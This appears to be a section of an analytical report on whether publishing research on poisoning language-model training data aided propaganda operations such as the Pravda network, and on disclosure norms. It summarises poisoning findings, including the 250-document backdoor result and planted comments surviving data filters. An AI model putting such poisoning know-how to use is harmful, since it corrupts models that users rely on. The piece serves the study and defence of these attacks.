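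The Pravda network published an estimated 6,000 to 8,000 articles a day in 2024. The American Sunlight Project's sample, taken in early 2025 before its report appeared, implied about 10,000 a day, excluding the site aimed at the United States. The average for all of 2025 was 18,600. Output was therefore probably already rising before the watchdogs drew attention to chatbots, and it rose further in the months afterward. The sample is too small, and there are too many other possible causes, to tell whether the attention had any effect.

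There is less evidence that the 250-document result encouraged the network. Its average output fell slightly in 2026. The network publishes 250 articles in less than half an hour, so an operator who took the result literally would also have had a reason to publish fewer.

No published file shows the agency using a chatbot audit to ask for money. It is plausible that it did, because the documents show that it treated attention as success, but they contain no evidence that attention to AI persuaded anyone to approve the 2026 plans.

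### Whether the papers pointed to weak targets

Researchers have identified weak points, including many smaller Wikipedias, languages with few web pages, and the subjects on which chatbots most often cite propaganda.

The known campaigns did not choose their targets by looking for languages with little competing text. The Social Design Agency planned its encyclopedias for Germany and Armenia. German has plenty of web text, and the three Armenian sites that Bloomberg found used pages from Russian-language Wikipedia, even though a model developer would have far less competing text in Armenian. The proposal for Armenia was dated less than two months before the country's election, which explains the choice of Armenia better than any feature of training data.

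The Pravda network publishes in some small languages, but its operators had already expanded to dozens of languages by early 2025, and automatic translation made each new one easy to add. The Israeli-funded sites publish in English, the language with the most competing text.

Future operators could make better use of the published findings. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for the ordinary comments they replaced. An operator with thousands of paid commenters could have guessed that some comments get into training data, but probably not how many do, or that advertisements fail to get in.

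Watchdogs can give away similar information. DFRLab's audit explains why Common Crawl missed the articles on a set of Chinese-linked sites, so the sites' operators could read it and fix the problem. Revealing such information is the most credible way publications could help a competent propagandist, because measuring a developer's filters takes skills that a propaganda contractor may not have. There is no evidence that this has happened yet, and the study of comments is only five months old.

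### Anthropic's reasons for publishing

When Anthropic announced the 250-document result, it admitted that publication could encourage attackers but gave several reasons to expect a net benefit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it took part in the work to raise awareness and prompt others to protect their models.

Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model, so the developer can check them with methods the attacker did not foresee. This is a good argument about an attacker who poisons a dataset once. It has some support from the case of Tilde, a Latvian developer that removed the Pravda sites from its training data after watchdogs had listed them.

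The argument fits a continuing campaign less well. The Pravda operators publish every day, have changed their web addresses several times and get another chance with each new crawl. Inspection helps only if developers know what to look for, and a secret trigger or a well-written false story is hard to spot among billions of documents. When chatbots search the web, the operator can act after developers have, by publishing on a site they have not yet blocked.

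Anthropic's best reason for publishing was that defenders should not be caught unaware by attacks they thought impossible. Developers who believed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training text would have expected larger models to be safer, and they would have been wrong about at least one kind of backdoor. The result has also led to more research, including the studies of comments and of backdoors in AI agents. It is harder to find a developer that has changed its practice because of the result, though companies seldom announce such changes.

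Anthropic also argued that the result would be less useful to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set.

This is true for hobbyists. Common Crawl saved only 14 pages from Poison Fountain's own service in six months. Access is less of an obstacle for state-linked operators, as the Pravda articles in Common Crawl show. They lack a way to outweigh accurate text on the same subject, and the 250-document result does not help them do that. Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds for propagandists, but mostly for a different reason.

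Anthropic's example, that an attacker sure of getting one page included could make it longer, is also doubtful. Souly and colleagues suspected that the number of separate adjustments to the model matters. If so, one enormous page may be less effective than 250 ordinary ones.

Anthropic also says in the announcement that the low number makes poisoning "far more accessible to potential attackers", which seems to conflict with the claim that the result is of little use to them. Both statements can be true if the result mainly changes what attackers believe they can do. In that case, the risk Anthropic accepted was mainly that it would encourage attackers, and that risk would have depended as much on the publicity as on the paper.

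### The case for restraint

The most developed argument for holding back some AI research appears in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which predates all of these experiments. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the staged release borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

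Shevlane and Dafoe reply that disclosing flaws works for software because of conditions that may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy gives little protection. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to make a building's master key from an ordinary lock and its key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks all over the world.

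One proposed approach is to weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders also depends on whether a good remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. Publication helps attackers most when they are capable enough to apply an idea but not to discover it.

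Shevlane and Dafoe argue for restraint because social weaknesses are hard to fix. In one case, criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update can change. Detectors may not solve the problem, since attackers can test their material against a detector and keep whatever gets through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases". They do not count the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

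They also reject the common defence that somebody else would soon publish the same result, because if every team reasons that way, nobody shows restraint. They suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

That suggestion is especially relevant here, because each poisoning paper looks less dangerous when another piece of the attack is missing. Carlini and colleagues showed how to get material into a dataset but did not train a poisoned language model. Souly and colleagues measured how much poison one backdoor needs, and Anthropic defended publication by saying that access to training data was the harder part. Graf and colleagues then measured access through comments, using the 250-document figure as their target. An attacker can now read all three, so the argument that justified each paper does not justify the whole series, even though the papers together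 are still more a guide to planting gibberish than propaganda.

By the Goldilocks zone test, the big operators had little to gain from most of this work. TigerWeb could already publish millions of articles, and a state could hire people to repeat many of the experiments. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Smaller groups that can run a few websites but can't train a model would learn more from published measurements, as would propaganda contractors with many writers and few engineers.

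### What withholding each result would have changed

Withholding the 2023 paper would have done little to hinder attackers. People who bought expired domains to spread malware could have worked out how to target an image dataset, and no propagandist is known to have tried this. Withholding it would have hurt defenders more, because the paper prompted six datasets to add file hashes and provided the basis for much of the US National Security Agency's advice on web datasets.

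The 250-document result is harder to judge. The researchers trained 72 models to find it, which few attackers could have done, so secrecy might have kept the number from them for some time. Anyone trying to plant a backdoor could use it to decide how many pages to write. Large AI companies could afford to repeat the experiment, and one of them helped to run it. Secrecy would mainly have affected smaller developers, academics and governments, who would have gone on assuming that a bigger training set was safer. Publishing the result therefore helped defenders, but less than in 2023, because there is no simple remedy.

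The case for withholding something is strongest for the study of comments, because it measures the step that an attacker cannot easily see. Graf and colleagues also released their analysis code, which saves an attacker work, although the filters they tested were already public and a skilled attacker could have built a similar test without their help. But the study also gave developers much more reason to treat comments separately from articles, which could remove much of the weakness. It also found that post-training erased most of the planted preferences in the larger models, which gives propagandists some reason not to try.

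Keeping the state-media study secret would have done almost nothing to hinder the governments it describes, because they controlled their press long before chatbots existed. At most, it would have denied them a reason to publish more. It would also have kept chatbot users from learning that the answers can depend on the language of the question.

The watchdogs faced a similar choice about whether to publicize the Pravda network. If they had kept quiet, its operators would have had fewer headlines to show a client, but Tilde would have had less reason to put the sites on its list. The watchdogs could have kept most of the benefit by naming the sites but making more modest claims about the network's effect on chatbots.

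### Between full release and secrecy

Researchers can warn the people responsible before publishing, as Carlini and colleagues did. The team also offered backup hashes for the datasets whose original images it still had. Advance warning works best when a problem has a known owner and a known fix. It is less useful for Common Crawl because nobody can tell which of its billions of pages are poisoned. For the 250-document result, researchers would have to warn every company that trains language models, and none of them could install a simple fix.

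Delaying publication of the details makes sense if defenders can use the time. After OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, two master's students built and published their own version to show that others could replicate it. Publishing the details of the poisoning research a few months later might have let developers test their filters first, but it would not have changed the Pravda network, which does not depend on those details.

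Researchers can also publish their results without tools. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code helps the least skilled attackers most, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. The 250,000 downloads of Nightshade, a program for altering images, support their point. A paper without code can still lead others to write their own, so withholding code slows attackers but doesn't stop them. In the study of comments, the estimate that about one attempt in 740 succeeds is enough to alert developers. Researchers could share the code only with people who maintain datasets, though this would make the estimate harder for anyone else to check.

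Researchers could also share a full result privately with developers. That would keep it out of the news, and news coverage is the most plausible way for a paper to encourage a propagandist. But someone would have to decide who counts as a developer, and the largest companies would be the easiest to include. A smaller developer such as Tilde, whose model covers the small European languages that may be most exposed, could easily be left out.
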